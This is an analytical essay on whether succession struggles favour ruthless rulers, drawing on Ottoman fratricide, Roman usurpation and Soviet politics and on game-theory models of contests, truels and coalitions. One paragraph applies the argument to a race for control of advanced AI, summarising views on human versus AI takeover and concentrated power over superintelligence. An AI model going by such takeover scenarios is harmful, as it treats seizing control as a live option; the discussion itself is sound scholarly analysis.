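# Do succession struggles select for ruthless rulers? Ottoman, Roman and Bolshevik evidence and the race for control of AI

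## What would it mean for a succession contest to select for ruthlessness?

A succession struggle is a contest over who will hold supreme power in a state. In some states such struggles broke out only when the usual arrangements for succession failed, while in others they were the usual arrangement, or close to it. For example, Ottoman princes fought and killed their brothers for the throne, Roman generals took it with their legions, and the leading Bolsheviks manoeuvred for years to replace Lenin. One could conclude from the winners that these contests favour ruthlessness, because a contender who is willing to lie, betray and kill can do everything a scrupulous contender can do, and more. On this argument, the least scrupulous contender should win.

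The argument is plausible, but it overlooks that nobody takes supreme power alone, and potential allies may avoid a contender known for treachery. Whether the extra options that ruthlessness provides outweigh the lost trust is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between a barracks, a palace and a party committee. The claim is also vague about what ruthlessness is and whom the winner is supposed to be more ruthless than.

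### Open and fixed succession

Under open succession, several people may claim supreme power, and a contest decides among them. The Ottoman Empire worked this way for its first three centuries. Kunt (2003), in *Sultan, Dynasty and State in the Ottoman Empire*, traces the practice to the Eurasian steppe. A sultan gave each of his grown sons a province to govern. He named no heir and gave the eldest no priority, and when he died the sons competed until one prevailed.

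Under fixed succession, a rule known in advance, such as eldest son or eldest male, determines the next ruler. Denmark eventually adopted such a rule. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) reports a study by Kurrild-Klitgaard of coups against Danish monarchs between 935 and 1849, which found that automatic hereditary succession made coups rarer. Many real arrangements fall between fixed succession and open contest. By the late sixteenth century, Ottoman sultans were sending only one son out to govern, and people expected him to succeed, though no law guaranteed it.

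The historian Edward Gibbon, in *The History of the Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* (1776), thought that the rule of succession affected how rulers behaved. Where everyone accepts the heir's right, he wrote, "the conscious security disarms the cruelty of the monarch". In third-century Rome, a soldier of any birth might hope to reach a rank from which "a single crime" would give him the empire. Gibbon's hereditary king is mild because nobody threatens him, and the same man might have been cruel if he had faced many rivals, so the remark about security is about how a ruler's situation affects his behavior rather than about selection.

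### What counts as ruthlessness

Ruthlessness here means being more willing to harm others for power or advantage than other people would be when facing the same choice. A ruler who executes ten rivals when any of his competitors would have executed twenty is relatively mild by this definition, however bad he looks beside a modern prime minister. The number of a ruler's victims is therefore weak evidence of his ruthlessness unless we also consider what the other contenders would have done.

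Winners may also differ from losers in ability, ambition and luck, any of which is easily mistaken for ruthlessness. The Ottomans themselves justified open succession as a test of ability, which they expected the worthiest prince to win. A prince who raises troops quickly, keeps his officers loyal and strikes first will look ruthless afterwards, though a good part of that may be competence. Geography was one source of luck. As Kunt points out, the prince who reached the capital first after a sultan's death had an enormous advantage, so a father's choice of provinces for his sons could go a long way towards deciding the succession.

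Ambition is harder to separate from ruthlessness. In "The Impulse to Power", the opening chapter of his 1938 book *Power*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that where no institution such as hereditary monarchy limits who may hold power, the people who want it most are, broadly speaking, the most likely to get it. Such a system selects for love of power, but what ambitious people then do depends on what works. Russell observed elsewhere in the book that a man could not easily rise in the medieval Church without piety, learning or statesmanship, and that a British prime minister could not strengthen his position by murdering the Leader of the Opposition. In Renaissance Italy, where power was "naked" (it rested on force, with little tradition or consent behind it), Cesare Borgia could set about exterminating the families of the lords he had dispossessed.

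These traits may also occur together, which makes it hard to tell which of them helped a contender win. Philosophers of biology distinguish selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it, which Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, explains with the example of hearts. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. If animals with hearts outbreed animals without them, both traits spread, but only the pumping caused the success. There was selection of both traits, but selection for pumping alone. By the same standard, a contest selects for ruthlessness only if ruthlessness itself helps contenders win. If bold commanders win and also happen to be callous, the contest selects for boldness, and the callousness is a by-product.

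Anyone hoping to redesign a succession contest should care whether cruelty itself helped contenders win or merely accompanied a trait that did, because removing the rewards for cruelty changes nothing if there never were any. People who have to live under the winner may not care. Biologists can settle such questions by experiment, disabling one trait and leaving the other intact, but historians have to rely on contenders who had one trait without the other, such as capable but scrupulous generals or cruel and inept princes, and there are never many of them.

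### Four explanations of a cruel winner

If the winner of a succession contest turns out to be cruel, one explanation is a selection effect. He was already ruthless, and ruthless people tend to win such contests.

Another is a transformation effect, in which fighting for power or holding it changed his character or conduct. Russell gave an extreme version in 1938, after the bombing of Guernica. He wondered whether any humanity could survive in people who had climbed to power by destroying whole cities, and suspected that those who began with human feelings might end up worse than those who had no pity to suppress. This is a conjecture, but it shows that transformation and selection can have very different implications. If Russell was right, picking a kinder contender would not help and might even produce a worse ruler.

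Some acts are role requirements, meaning that an office demands them of whoever holds it. The Ottoman sultans Murad III and Mehmed III, who took the throne in 1574 and 1595, were each the expected successor, and their brothers were children living in the palace. Each man still had all his brothers strangled. Ottoman practice sanctioned the killing, and neither man had fought anyone for the throne, so the act, though terrible, is poor evidence about either man's character.

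Custom may not be the only reason for such killings. In a model that Egorov and Sonin describe, a winner who spares a beaten rival has to face him again, and a winner who has just overthrown a known killer has extra reason to kill him, for fear of what he would do if he came back. A royal claimant is in particular danger because he cannot convincingly give up a claim he holds by birth. Egorov and Sonin offer this as a reason dynastic monarchies are more likely than military dictatorships to execute fallen rulers. These incentives apply even to a winner with an ordinary temperament.

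Finally, the winner may have been no crueller than his rivals, and hostile or flattering sources may have distorted the picture. Winners can reward friendly chroniclers and punish hostile ones. Historians writing for a usurper have good reason to blacken the ruler he replaced, as those writing for the next dynasty do to blacken the usurper. Chroniclers tidied the record even when the succession was uncontested. Selim II, for example, had no surviving brother to fight when his father died on campaign in 1566. He took the throne in Istanbul with hardly any ceremony, then had to travel to the army near Belgrade for a proper accession. Ottoman histories date his reign from Istanbul, which Kunt attributes to a wish to hide the gap. If chroniclers altered the record of something so harmless, they probably did the same for the fratricidal wars.

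That does not mean a historian can simply believe the opposite of what an official chronicle says. In Egorov and Sonin's simple model of censorship, citizens want to keep a strong ruler and remove a weak one. They think their own ruler is strong with probability θ, which is below one half, so without further news they would remove the ruler. The ruler commits in advance to a policy of always issuing a favourable report if strong and sometimes issuing one if weak. The ruler does best by adding false reports until a favourable report is as likely to be false as true, because beyond that point citizens stop heeding it. The citizens then keep the ruler with probability 2θ. If θ is 0.3, the ruler survives 60 per cent of the time instead of never. The model describes citizens judging a ruler's strength rather than historians judging a ruler's kindness, but one result seems to carry over. Flattery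 has to contain a good deal of truth to work, and a reader centuries later cannot easily tell which parts are true.

### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

The most useful evidence is how the contestants behaved before the contest. If there was a selection effect, the eventual winner should already have been harming people for advantage when rivals in similar positions were not. If there was a transformation effect, his early record should be unremarkable and the change should come later. If a role requirement fully explains his cruelty, it should be limited to the acts that the office demands, as with a sultan who kills his brothers and then governs mildly. Writers who know that a man became a tyrant tend to find signs of it in his boyhood, so testimony from before anyone knew the outcome is much better evidence than later memoirs.

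The losers' record matters just as much, and historians usually know less about it. If the defeated brothers also raised armies and killed hostages, these acts do not set the winner apart. A fair comparison counts only what each contender did before the contest ended, because a winner may go on to spend thirty years on the throne committing cruelties, while a loser may be dead within the month. Counting lifetime victims would make winners look worse than losers even if a coin toss had decided the contest.

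Rulers who came to power without a contest provide a further check. If they behaved as badly as the men who fought their way up, the cause is probably the office or the experience of power rather than the contest. Gibbon's point about security complicates a comparison between hereditary kings and usurpers, because they differ in how safe they feel as well as in how they were chosen. A better comparison is between contested and uncontested rulers within a system of open succession. Murad III held the same office, under the same customs, as the sultans who had fought for it, so a difference between him and them would be better evidence about the fighting than a difference between a sultan and a king of Denmark.

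There is no general remedy for distorted sources, but it helps when accounts by people with opposing interests agree, or when administrative records that nobody wrote for posterity support a chronicle.

### More ruthless than whom?

The claim that contests select for ruthlessness can mean that winners are more ruthless than ordinary people. A stronger version is that they are more ruthless than the average contender. The strongest version, which the popular claim usually implies, is that the winner is the most ruthless contender.

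Evidence for one of these is often no evidence for the next. If five princes drew lots for the throne, the most ruthless would still win one time in five, so a single case in which he won shows almost nothing. Five wins for the most ruthless prince in ten such contests would be stronger evidence, because chance alone would produce a result at least that lopsided only about 3 per cent of the time. This assumes that someone can reliably rank the five by ruthlessness, which is doubtful for most historical princes. With only two contenders, the one who is more ruthless than their average is also the most ruthless, and a coin toss would pick him half the time.

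Selection also happens before the contest starts, through who chooses to enter. Suppose that only the most ruthless tenth of a country's officers would ever consider seizing the throne, and that luck alone decides which of them wins. The winner will on average be more ruthless than 95 per cent of officers, even though the contest did not select for ruthlessness. Strong selection at entry can even weaken selection afterwards, because contenders who are all very ruthless differ little in ruthlessness, so ability or luck has more effect on who wins.

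Entry matters more when contenders can choose whether to compete. Gibbon noted that contests in the East usually stayed within the reigning house, whereas in Rome anyone might aspire to the throne. An Ottoman prince was a contender from birth, and a victorious brother would probably kill him even if he stayed out of the fight. A Roman general usually had to decide to rebel, although his troops sometimes pushed him into it. The Bolshevik leaders had all chosen to join a revolutionary party years before Lenin's death. So if a Roman emperor was more ruthless than most Romans, that may only show what sort of man rebels, while an Ottoman sultan who was more ruthless than his brothers is better evidence that the fight itself selected for ruthlessness.

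The arguments about entry and victory have recently been applied to artificial intelligence. An AI race is a competition among firms, states or people within them to be first to control AI far more capable than their rivals'. The winner would become the controller, the person or group whose instructions the most capable systems follow, so any promise to share the gains depends partly on who wins. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a research note, makes the entry argument that people vary enormously in kindness and that those willing to seize power are more likely to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous, though it adds that a winner who is already secure may have less reason to mistreat anyone. In a written debate, *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one...* (2026), a writer who posts as cousin_it argues that helping ordinary people puts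 a competitor at a disadvantage, so the likely winners are those who care about them least. Seth Herd, the other debater, thinks the powerful are only modestly worse than average in temperament, and notes that people often gain power by seeming trustworthy. In a longer companion piece, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Herd grants that competition for power both favours bad people and makes them worse, but expects truly secure power to undo much of the damage, since such a ruler could be generous while giving up almost nothing. Herd admits that these are guesses and that he found almost no close analysis of the question by anyone else.

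## What do models of power struggles predict about who wins?

### Hayek's argument

The best-known argument that power goes to the ruthless is *Why the Worst Get on Top*, a chapter of the economist Friedrich Hayek's book *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). Hayek thought a totalitarian system would keep decent people away from the top. He was answering people who believed that the crimes of Nazi Germany and other totalitarian states were an accident of who had founded them, and that decent people could have run the same system decently.

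Hayek started with the movement that brings a dictator to power, which has to be a large group whose members agree closely enough to act together. He gave three reasons to expect the worst of such a group. First, educated people tend to disagree about values, so anyone who wants a large, like-minded following has to appeal to cruder tastes. Second, the following grows by taking in gullible people, who will accept a creed if they hear it loudly and often enough. Third, the leader finds the group an enemy, because people unite more easily around hatred of an enemy than around a plan.

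Careers inside the regime are more relevant to contests for power. A totalitarian state needs people to spy, deceive and intimidate. People with ordinary morals are reluctant to do this work, and the posts offer them little except power. So "the readiness to do bad things becomes a path to promotion and power". Because people reach the highest offices through these posts, those at the top have already shown that they are willing to do such work.

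Hayek's account seems plausible for how a secret police fills its ranks, but it is weaker for succession. The officials he describes rise because a leader who already holds power finds them useful. He says little about how contenders for the leadership deal with one another, or why anyone would ally with a man who has a reputation for treachery. He also conceded that if a country turned fascist without violence, "we might expect to get a better type of leader", so he apparently thought that the kind of contest mattered as well as the kind of state.

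### A contest between two people

A simple model quantifies Hayek's intuition. Two contenders compete for a prize worth V to each. They exert efforts x₁ and x₂, and the first wins with probability x₁/(x₁ + x₂), his share of the total effort. Economists call this a Tullock contest, and Klunover (2020) notes in *Nice guys don't always finish last* that they often use it to study lobbying.

Let each unit of effort cost the first contender c₁ and the second c₂. Part of the cost is money and time, and part is the discomfort of doing things one believes to be wrong, so scruples raise it. The first contender does best to add effort until one more unit costs exactly as much as the extra chance of winning is worth to him:

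V·x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = c₁

The same reasoning for his rival gives:

V·x₁/(x₁ + x₂)² = c₂

Dividing the first equation by the second shows that x₂/x₁ = c₁/c₂, so each contender's effort is inversely proportional to his cost. The first contender's chance of winning is therefore

p₁ = c₂/(c₁ + c₂)

If his scruples double his costs and the two are otherwise alike, he wins one time in three.

That is a serious handicap, but other traits can cancel it. In this model, a contender's chances depend on how much he wants the prize relative to how burdensome he finds effort, so a man who finds effort twice as burdensome as his rival does, but wants the throne twice as badly, has an even chance. The handicap also shrinks when luck plays a larger part. If the odds depend on the square roots of the two efforts, extra effort makes less difference, and the scrupulous contender wins 41 per cent of the time.

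A scrupulous contender does even worse against several ruthless rivals than against one. In this model, if he faces two opponents with half his costs, his best choice is to make no effort and drop out. So if power struggles depended only on who tries hardest, scruples would be an even greater disadvantage in crowded contests than in two-person ones.

But the model leaves out allies. Scruples can only hurt a contender in it, because nobody is more willing to help him if he keeps his word. In the model, scruples also make every kind of effort harder, including raising money and drilling troops, though a scrupulous person's conscience may object only to a few methods.

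### When rivals can offset dirty tricks

Klunover studied contests in which scruples rule out one method without making the others harder or easier to use. Four people play a knockout tournament. Two are "hawks", who can sabotage an opponent as well as work to improve their own chances, and two are "doves", who never sabotage anyone. Each hawk meets a dove in the first round, and the winners meet in the final.

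Sabotage subtracts from the victim's effort. In the final, a dove who faces a hawk expects this and works just enough harder to make up the loss, so each has an even chance of winning. The hawk can't stop, because he would fall behind an opponent who is working that hard, so he uses resources on sabotage without improving his chances. Reaching the final is therefore worth slightly more to a dove than to a hawk, so the dove tries harder in the first round and wins it more than half the time. Since finals are even, a dove is more likely than a hawk to win the whole tournament.

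The dove's advantage is tiny. Klunover puts the chance that a dove wins at 53.4 per cent in one worked example, but this looks like a mistake, because the equations for that example give about 50.9 per cent. In a second example, which treats luck differently, the chance is 50.5 per cent. These examples are better evidence that willingness to sabotage can be useless than that gentleness helps.

Even that conclusion depends on the victim being able to undo the damage. An office worker can make up for a colleague's rumours by working longer hours, but extra effort can't help a prince whose brother has poisoned him. The prize must also be large, because otherwise a hawk may lose more through sabotage than he can hope to win. Klunover cites a study by Anderson and colleagues (2020), which found that selfish, combative and manipulative people had no advantage in pursuing power at work. That fits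 the model, though one would expect the model to fit workplaces best.

Schaffer's economic model in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* suggests the opposite. A firm that gives up some profit to hurt its competitors lowers its own chance of survival, but if it hurts them more than itself, it is still likelier to survive than they are. This works when firms have market power. The same logic could apply to a struggle between two or three contenders, where being ahead of the others matters more than being well off. But with three or more contenders, one who accepts a loss to hurt a single rival also helps the others.

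### The three-way duel

In a well-known puzzle about three people with pistols, that favour is large enough to make the worst shot the most likely to survive. Wolfram Research's *Are You a Math Genius?* traces the game to a 1946 puzzle book by Clark Kinnaird. The economist Martin Shubik studied it in a 1954 paper called "Does the Fittest Necessarily Survive?", and the biologist Archetti (2011) later named the effect "survival of the weakest".

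*Triple Duel* (Lee 1999) sets out a standard version of the three-person duel. Smith always hits his target, Brown hits 80 per cent of the time and Jones 50 per cent. They draw lots for the firing order, then take turns firing one shot each until only one is alive. Each knows how well the others shoot and may aim wherever he likes.

Smith and Brown each see the other as the main danger, so they fire at each other. Jones does best to fire into the air while both are alive. If he killed Smith, Brown would have the next shot at him, and Jones would survive only one time in nine. If he killed Brown, Smith would certainly kill him. By waiting, he gets the first shot at whoever is left.

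Because Jones is wasting his shots, the result depends on whether Smith or Brown fires first, and the lots make these equally likely.

- If Smith goes first, he kills Brown. Jones then has one shot at Smith, which hits half the time, and if it misses, Smith kills him.
- If Brown goes first, he kills Smith 80 per cent of the time. Jones then shoots first in a duel with Brown, which Jones wins with probability 5/9.
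- If Brown goes first and misses, Smith kills him, and Jones again has one shot at Smith.

Smith therefore survives with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × 0.2 × ½, or 30 per cent. Brown survives with probability ½ × 0.8 × 4/9, or 17.8 per cent. Jones survives in the remaining 52.2 per cent of cases, which matches Martin Gardner's solution, reproduced in the University of Cambridge's *Teatime Teaser Answers*.

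Jones succeeds partly because the rules let him waste a shot without losing his place in the order. Amengual and Toral's *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* analyses a version in which the next shooter is always chosen at random. With the same three hit rates, and everyone aiming at his strongest opponent, the best shot survives 29.0 per cent of the time, the middle one 34.8 per cent and the worst 36.2 per cent. The worse shots still survive more often, but the gaps are much smaller than with a fixed order.

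The best shot does worse because the players choose their targets. Toral and Amengual's *Distribution of winners in truel games* shows that if all three picked targets at random, each would win in proportion to his accuracy, with chances of 43.5, 34.8 and 21.7 per cent. When they aim deliberately, the best shot's chance of winning falls by about 14 percentage points and the worst shot's rises by the same amount.

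Toral and Amengual's formulas imply that when the shooter in a three-way duel is picked at random, the worst shot has better odds of winning than the best only if he is at least 41 per cent as accurate as the best. A sufficiently dominant contender can therefore win even though everyone else targets him. When Toral and Amengual considered many such duels among random trios, the best shots still won most often. If the worst shot always fired first and the best last, players of middling skill did best.

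The outcome also depends on what happens to the losers. Amengual and Toral considered a version in which a successful shot converts the opponent to the shooter's side instead of killing him. With the same three hit rates, the strongest side again becomes the most likely winner, with a 38.6 per cent chance, because each success gives it another supporter. A general who takes over a defeated rival's legions is in a similar position. So strong contenders should do better when the losers' followers change sides than when they die or go home.

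However, accuracy is different from ruthlessness. All three men are trying to kill the other two, and Jones fires into the air because it improves his chances. Looking dangerous is a disadvantage in this duel, so ruthlessness hurts a contender if it makes him look more dangerous, but a ruthless man who seems weak may do very well.

### Coalitions that hold together

Unlike the duellists, contenders for a throne can usually make alliances. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) models struggles in which people can join forces but cannot make binding promises. Each person has a fixed amount of power, and a group with more than half of the total can throw out everyone else. The survivors are then tempted to do the same again, because each member gets more in a smaller group. Anyone deciding whether to join a group therefore has to consider whom it would throw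 out next.

Suppose four people have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The strongest has 10 of the 22 units, less than a majority, so he cannot win alone. He needs a winning coalition, the people whose support a ruler needs to take and keep power. Any one of the others would give him a majority, but once the two of them had removed the rest, he could remove his weaker partner too. Two partners would be no safer, because even 4 and 5 together have only 9 units against his 10. The others would therefore not join him.

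The other three have 3, 4 and 5 units, which together are enough to remove him. Any two of them could then remove the third. But if the members with 4 and 5 units did so, the stronger could then remove the weaker, so the weaker refuses to take part. The same is true of any other pair, and no member can beat the other two by himself. The coalition of three therefore holds together, even though its members would betray one another if they gained by it.

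The strongest member can survive under a different balance of power. If the members have powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the three weaker ones could again remove the strongest, but the member with 7 would then be stronger than the other two combined and would throw them out. Those two foresee this and do not join. The stable group is 4, 7 and 10, which removes the weakest member. The strongest is also safe if he can win alone, as he could in the first example with 13 units of power instead of 10. He is in danger when he can threaten each of the others but cannot beat all of them together.

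Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate this with Lavrentiy Beria, who became the most powerful man in the Soviet Union when Stalin died in March 1953. Within four months the other members of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, overthrew him. Trotsky's isolation after Lenin's death looks like another case. But the economists chose the power levels in their Soviet example already knowing the outcome, so its fit doesn't test the model.

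Laboratory experiments are better evidence that people combine against the strong. *Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation* describes early experiments in which three players raced along a board. One player moved three spaces for each point on the die and the others moved two, so the strong player would always win if everyone played alone. Any two players could pool their strength and split the prize. The strong player ended up in a coalition in only 28.9 per cent of cases, compared with the two thirds expected if pairs had formed at random. Only money was at stake in these games, not the players' lives.

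Everyone in the coalition model is equally willing to betray an ally, so the model cannot show directly whether treachery helps a contender win. It does suggest that a reputation for honesty could help. If the survivors divide the spoils in proportion to their power, as the model allows, the person with power 3 in the first example gets a quarter of the spoils after helping to remove the strongest. If the strongest were known to keep his word, he could promise that person a third instead. Together they would have 13 of the 22 units of power, enough to remove the others, but he falls because nobody can believe such a promise from him.

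A contender who needs allies can lose because of a reputation for treachery. But a liar whom everyone believes would do as well as an honest man until his first betrayal, and perhaps better afterwards. Contenders who hide their ruthlessness well may therefore have an advantage, especially if the rivals have not known one another for long.

The model also assumes that everyone knows how strong everyone else is, that strength does not change, and that losers can never return. In real struggles, contenders misjudge one another and exiles return with armies. The model's predictions are also sensitive to small changes in membership. Under majority rule, adding or removing one person always makes a stable coalition unstable, so a single death can undo a settlement that had lasted for years.

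### What to do with the loser

*The Killing Game* (Egorov and Sonin, 2005) models when the winner of a power struggle is better off sparing a beaten rival. In each period, a challenger may fight the ruler, with a fixed probability of winning. The winner then decides whether to execute the loser. If he spares the loser, the same rival is back in the next period. If he executes him, either a new challenger appears at once or the winner gets one quiet period before the next fight.

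Everyone can see how many people a ruler has executed, and a known killer is less likely to be spared when he loses power. A winner therefore has to weigh a quieter reign now against a greater risk of being executed later.

Whether a winner should kill his defeated rival depends on what he expects others to do. If later winners will kill him anyway, mercy gains him nothing, so he may as well kill. A custom of killing can therefore always sustain itself. In some conditions a custom of mercy can too, and then two rivals repeatedly remove each other from office without either executing the other.

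Winning a fight can be worth much more under the merciful custom than under the murderous one. Suppose a period in power is worth 10 to a ruler, being executed is a loss of 5, every fight is even, and an executed rival has a one-in-five chance of being replaced immediately. Suppose also that people value each future period 5 per cent less than the one before. By Egorov and Sonin's formulas, winning a fight is then worth 105 under the merciful custom and 28 under the murderous one. A ruler under the murderous custom would prefer the merciful one, but he cannot establish it by being merciful on his own.

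In mixed cases, each execution a ruler orders raises the chance that the next victor will execute him. Once that is certain, he has nothing more to lose by killing, so he kills every time.

Egorov and Sonin draw several predictions from this. Mercy should be easier to sustain where rulers expect to be overthrown, since they are likely to need it themselves. It should also be easier where a dead rival is quickly replaced, because killing him then gives the ruler little time without a challenger. In a dynasty only a few relatives can claim the throne, so killing them does reduce the danger. Dynastic rulers therefore have another reason to execute rivals, besides the fact that a claim held by birth is hard to renounce. Executions should also cluster, because each one gives the next winner more reason to kill.

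They compare the Ottoman dynasty, where killing brothers became customary, with Venezuela between 1830 and 1964. Venezuela had no royal family, and almost any general could hope to become president. Of 56 changes of leader, 14 returned a former ruler to power. José Antonio Páez, for example, staged two failed coups against a successor, went into exile and came back years later as dictator. Only one ruler seems to have died violently during or soon after a coup, and he was apparently killed in the fighting.

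This evidence supports the theory, but only weakly, because Egorov and Sonin picked the two countries as illustrations and many other dynasties did not behave like the Ottomans. In late seventeenth-century Russia, two families each fought to put their own boy on the throne, and neither killed the other's boy when it had the chance. Egorov and Sonin treat this as a case of the merciful custom. A theory that permits both customs in similar conditions is hard to refute unless it can predict which one a dynasty will adopt.

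Russia also shows how hard it is to separate character from circumstances. The empress Elizabeth took the throne in a coup in 1741 and imprisoned the infant tsar Ivan VI, but let him live. Catherine the Great took it from her husband in 1762, and within six months the men she had sent to guard him killed him. Guards also killed Ivan soon after her accession. Egorov and Sonin suggest that Catherine had more to fear, since Elizabeth was a daughter of Peter the Great while Catherine was a minor German noblewoman with no hereditary claim. They may be right, but Catherine may also have been more ruthless, and two cases are too few to separate the explanations.

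The model's players are identical, so whether they kill depends on local custom, not character. Executing a loser does not improve anyone's odds in the next fight. But suppose a few contenders refuse to kill in a country where executing losers is the custom. They win the same share of their fights as anyone else but have to fight more often. With the numbers above, a ruler who spares his rivals lasts two periods on average, and one who executes them lasts 3.6. At a random moment, the ruler would therefore be more likely to be a killer, although ruthlessness did not help anyone win the throne.

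Egorov and Sonin mention one complication that they leave out of their model. A reputation for cruelty may frighten off weak challengers, but those who still rebel will then tend to be strong, so it is unclear whether the reputation would make a ruler safer.

### How strong is "reliably"?

These models show how ruthlessness could help or hurt a contender, but none of them measures how much it matters in real contests. We can still work out how strong the link between ruthlessness and winning would have to be for ruthless people to win reliably.

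In a simple model, each contender has a score for ruthlessness and a score for performance, which covers everything that decides the result, including ability, allies and luck. The best performer wins. Both scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is r. A contender who performs z standard deviations above average will then, on average, be r × z standard deviations more ruthless than the typical contender.

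The winner has the highest of n performance scores. With five contenders, the highest of five random draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If r is 0.3, the winner's expected ruthlessness is 0.3 × 1.16, or about 0.35 standard deviations above the average contender's. Other values work the same way:

| Number of contenders | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
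| 5 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.50 |

A correlation of 0.3 would be fairly strong for a single character trait, but the most ruthless of five contenders would still usually lose. They would win about 31 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent if ruthlessness made no difference. Someone 0.35 standard deviations above average is more ruthless than about 64 per cent of contenders, and about 36 per cent of winners would be less ruthless than the average contender. For the most ruthless of the five to win even half the time, the correlation would have to be about 0.65.

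A modest effect could still matter a great deal over many successions. A state that held twenty such contests would probably have had noticeably harsher rulers than one that drew lots among the same contenders. But we can't infer much about any particular ruler from the fact that he won.

The units in the table are standard deviations among the contenders, so if only very ruthless people entered the contest, 0.35 of a standard deviation may be a small difference in conduct.

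The calculation also assumes that more ruthlessness always helps, or always hurts, by the same amount. The models of duels and coalitions give reason to doubt this. A contender who will never strike first may lose to one who will, while a contender whom everybody fears may unite the others against him. If both happen, the winners will tend to be moderately ruthless. The correlation could then be close to zero even though ruthlessness strongly influenced who won.

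## Did Ottoman fratricide put the most ruthless prince on the throne?

For about two hundred years, a new Ottoman sultan usually had his brothers killed. These killings alone don't show that the most ruthless prince won the throne, because the two sultans who killed the most brothers never had to fight for it, and many of the dead were small children. The princes' actions while the throne was still open are better evidence.

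### How a prince became sultan

Every male descendant of the dynasty through the male line had a claim to the throne, because of an old Turkish belief that sovereignty belonged to the whole ruling family and that God decided who would exercise it. The legal historian Ekinci, in *Osmanlı Hukukunda Şehzade Katli* ("The Killing of Princes in Ottoman Law"), adds that naming an heir in advance could have shut out an abler prince, contrary to the Islamic principle that the worthiest man should rule.

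Princes went to their provinces from about the age of twelve, each with a small court that would follow him to the palace if he won the throne. The officials' careers depended on their prince's success, and Ekinci thinks they pushed some princes into competing. A household could also be a liability. In a letter translated in Ménage and Imber's *Ottoman Historical Documents* (2022), one prince's mother begged Bayezid II to dismiss her son's tutor and doctor, who she said kept him drunk so that they could do as they liked. Kunt writes that Bayezid's sons held large parts of Anatolia before any fighting began, because their own sons and sons-in-law governed neighbouring districts.

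When a sultan died, his sons raced for the capital, where the treasury was. They also needed the support of the household troops, above all the Janissaries, an infantry corps made up of the sultan's slaves. These troops tended to riot between reigns, so courtiers hid a sultan's death until his successor was close by. They hid Mehmed I's for forty days in 1421. For thirteen days after Murad II died in 1451, ministers held councils as usual and doctors pretended to treat the corpse. The few who knew could give one prince a long head start by telling him first.

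Princes also competed for the soldiers' support. In December 1512 Prince Ahmed, who was fighting his brother Selim, swore to give the Janissaries better pay and promotions, and to give their officers flowered velvet. He also told them repeatedly that he was not annoyed with them. He evidently worried that they feared his revenge, so at least one contender thought that looking vindictive would lose him support.

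### The fratricide law

The best-known text on fratricide is a clause in a law code attributed to Mehmed II, the conqueror of Constantinople. According to the clause, it is fitting for whichever of his descendants gains the throne to kill his brothers for the sake of *nizam-ı alem* (the order of the world, or roughly the public good), and most religious scholars allow it. Ekinci points out that the clause calls the killing fitting rather than necessary or obligatory.

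Historians disagree about whether Mehmed issued the code. Imber (2020), in *Bağnaz Bir Tevarüs*, a Turkish translation of a 2005 essay, argues that he did not. The oldest surviving manuscript dates from 1620. The rules about who dines with whom at the imperial council must be later than 1574, and the code describes the chief mufti in terms that would have been out of place much before then. The articles are also badly jumbled, with the fratricide clause between rules for military campaigns and one on palace pages' clothing. An official named Koca Hüseyin claimed to have extracted the code from the council's records in 1614, but Imber thinks he probably compiled it himself from various documents.

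Ekinci replies that scholars now accept the code as genuine. One defender attributes its disorder to Mehmed, who may have inserted points as they occurred to him. That would not explain the anachronisms, though later clerks could have added them to an older text. Imber's case that the surviving version of the code is late seems strong, but it is less clear that the fratricide clause is also late.

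The practice was older than Mehmed. The former Byzantine emperor John Kantakouzenos, who died in 1383, wrote that the Turks had "a barbaric law" of killing everyone who disputed the throne. Ekinci says Mehmed had no living brother to kill when he took power in 1451. This is probably wrong, because both a hostile and a loyal historian report such a killing. Doukas, the hostile Byzantine, describes how Mehmed had his eight-month-old brother Ahmed strangled, and Ibn Kemal, the loyal Ottoman, defends the killing, calling the baby "a foe to kingship".

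Ottoman sultans killed princes who had openly rebelled, princes they suspected of planning to, sometimes on very thin grounds, and princes who had done nothing but might rebel one day. Ekinci counts 61 princes killed over the dynasty's six centuries, 42 of them in the sixteenth century. He attributes 22 of the 61 deaths to revolt or conspiracy, which leaves 39 princes killed as a precaution. The true number of precautionary killings may be higher, because the sultan who ordered an execution also decided whether to call it punishment for revolt.

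### The successions from 1389 to 1617

| Accession | Contenders | What decided it | Who died | What is known of the winner beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1389, Bayezid I | Bayezid, Yakub | Commanders chose Bayezid on the battlefield | Yakub | Little that sets him apart from Yakub |
| 1413, Mehmed I | Süleyman, İsa, Musa, Mehmed | Eleven years of civil war | The other three | Fought his brothers, as they fought one another |
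| 1421, Murad II | Murad, three brothers | Their father's dying wish; ministers hid the death | Mustafa, after a revolt | His father's choice |
| 1451, Mehmed II | None besides Mehmed | No contest | His infant brother | Had reigned as a boy while his father was in retirement |
| 1481, Bayezid II | Bayezid, Cem | Janissaries held the capital for Bayezid, who then beat Cem | Cem's son; Cem died in exile | Provincial governor; no clear sign that he was harsher than Cem |
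| 1512, Selim I | Selim, Ahmed, Korkud | Selim deposed his father, then defeated his brothers | Both brothers and his nephews | Aggressive frontier governor; fought his father |
| 1520, Süleyman | None besides Süleyman | No contest | No brothers left to kill | Provincial governor |
| 1566, Selim II | Selim, Bayezid (their father had killed Mustafa) | Selim beat Bayezid with their father's troops, years before the accession | Bayezid | Cautious; Bayezid raised an army first |
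| 1574, Murad III | None besides Murad | Expected successor | 5 brothers, all under age | Provincial governor |
| 1595, Mehmed III | None besides Mehmed | Expected successor | 19 brothers, the eldest aged 11 | Provincial governor |
| 1603, Ahmed I | Ahmed, Mustafa | Courtiers enthroned Ahmed | Nobody | A boy of about 13 who had never held a post |
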